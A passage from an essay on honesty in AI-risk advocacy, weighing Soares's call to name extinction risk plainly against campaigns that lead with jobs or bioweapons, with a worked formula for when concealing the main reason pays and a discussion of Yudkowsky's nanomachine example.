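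*Lying increases trust in science* argues that transparency raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. An advocate who admits that a scenario is only a stand-in may therefore lose the trust of some listeners who would have believed a confident prediction. The article presents it as a problem that lying is currently the best way to increase trust. Its preferred solution is to teach people that science is fallible, so that admissions of error stop surprising them.

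### If the hidden reason comes out

Soares thinks listeners often sense a hidden reason before anyone reveals it. He told people he knew who had helped draft SB 1047 to be explicit about extinction. He wrote that a bill asking for annual reports would look "fishy" if people really believed that everyone was going to die. He cited remarks by Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance as signs that politicians saw only a growing industry and an attempt to regulate it, but the remarks he quoted are about regulation in general and don't mention the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a prominent opponent of the bill, did notice the worry about extinction, though the bill barely mentioned it. Her letter against the bill complained about "hypothetical existential risks".

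A campaigner who is tempted to hide the main reason can estimate when it would pay. Suppose that leading with jobs wins over *A* of every 100 listeners and leading with extinction wins over *B*. If the real reason comes out, only *C* of the *A* supporters stay. Let *q* be the chance that it comes out, and *t* the share of supporters whose support carries over to measures against extinction. Leading with jobs does more to prevent extinction if

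*t* × [*A*(1 − *q*) + *Cq*] > *B*.

With invented figures of *A* = 40, *B* = 25 and *C* = 10, and with everyone's support carrying over, hiding the reason does better than an honest campaign as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. If only 80 percent of supporters carry over, the limit falls to 29 percent. If fewer than 62.5 percent do, the campaign does worse than an honest one even if nobody finds out. Trippenbach and colleagues admit this danger when they say a campaign could stall. The chance of exposure also grows over time, so a secret with a 5 percent chance of coming out each year has a 40 percent chance of coming out within ten years.

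Trippenbach and colleagues explain their reasoning openly in their paper, and they also advise campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. But a voter who sees only an advertisement about jobs won't know that the people behind it fear extinction, and an opponent could point this out.

Campaigners can avoid this problem by stating their main reason once and then spending the rest of the meeting on a shared interest, such as jobs. In a footnote, Soares suggests that someone talking to a senator could state the belief, say that the senator doesn't have to agree, offer to discuss it at any time, and work together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

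### Examples the speaker does not find central

Soares also considers it cowardly to say that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. His objection applies when the speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing. Amodei, who has warned about biological weapons for years, could say the same thing without hiding a larger worry, and listeners couldn't tell the difference from the words alone.

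Whether an example chosen for effect deceives the listener depends partly on what they wanted to know. If they asked whether an AI could kill huge numbers of people, any example the speaker thinks possible is an honest answer. But if they asked what the speaker fears most, it is misleading to describe terrorists while really thinking about a misaligned AI. The speaker can fix this in one sentence by saying that engineered disease is the easiest route to picture, not the one they most expect.

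Soares asks for more than honesty in Saul's sense. His test is whether the speaker has "actually just straightforwardly named the key issue". Someone who talks only about terrorists fails this test even if they don't mean to create a false belief. Soares thinks this wastes the listener's attention and makes the next meeting harder, since a lawmaker who has heard only about bioweapons may be exasperated to learn a year later that the same person expects everyone to die.

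### Sincere beliefs that make poor examples

Yudkowsky seems to believe that a superintelligence could build deadly nanomachines, so he is being honest when he describes them. But an example also has to help the listener see how the main claim could be true, and honesty doesn't guarantee that. His explanation of why proteins are weak was also honest, but it unintentionally gave some readers a false idea of chemistry.

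A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* used nanobots as an example of being too frank with lawmakers about the future. An advocate who tells them that a misaligned superintelligence might use nanobots to turn all the matter in the universe into paperclips sounds a bit crazy, the commenter wrote, but one who says only that AI companies face less regulation than companies that research vaccines isn't frank enough to have an effect.

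Soares's advice doesn't require anyone to mention nanobots. He defines courage as naming the real problem plainly, and for him the problem is that companies are racing to build superintelligence, which could kill everyone. How it would do so is a detail. García Martínez similarly distinguishes the parts that hold a building up from a windowsill that isn't worth losing the permit over. She was writing about how to design and explain policy, but for ControlAI, the risk of extinction is clearly essential and the choice of weapon looks like a detail it could give up.

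Yudkowsky could reply that nanomachines matter to his argument because they show how an AI could survive without human industry, which a virus doesn't. He thinks listeners who miss this will underestimate the danger. That is a better reason to keep the example for listeners who ask how the AI would manage without people than to open with it.

An advocate who leaves out nanomachines because they sound strange still has to answer truthfully when someone asks about them. Yudkowsky did so when the host of his TED talk pressed him for possibilities, though he may have lost some of the audience.
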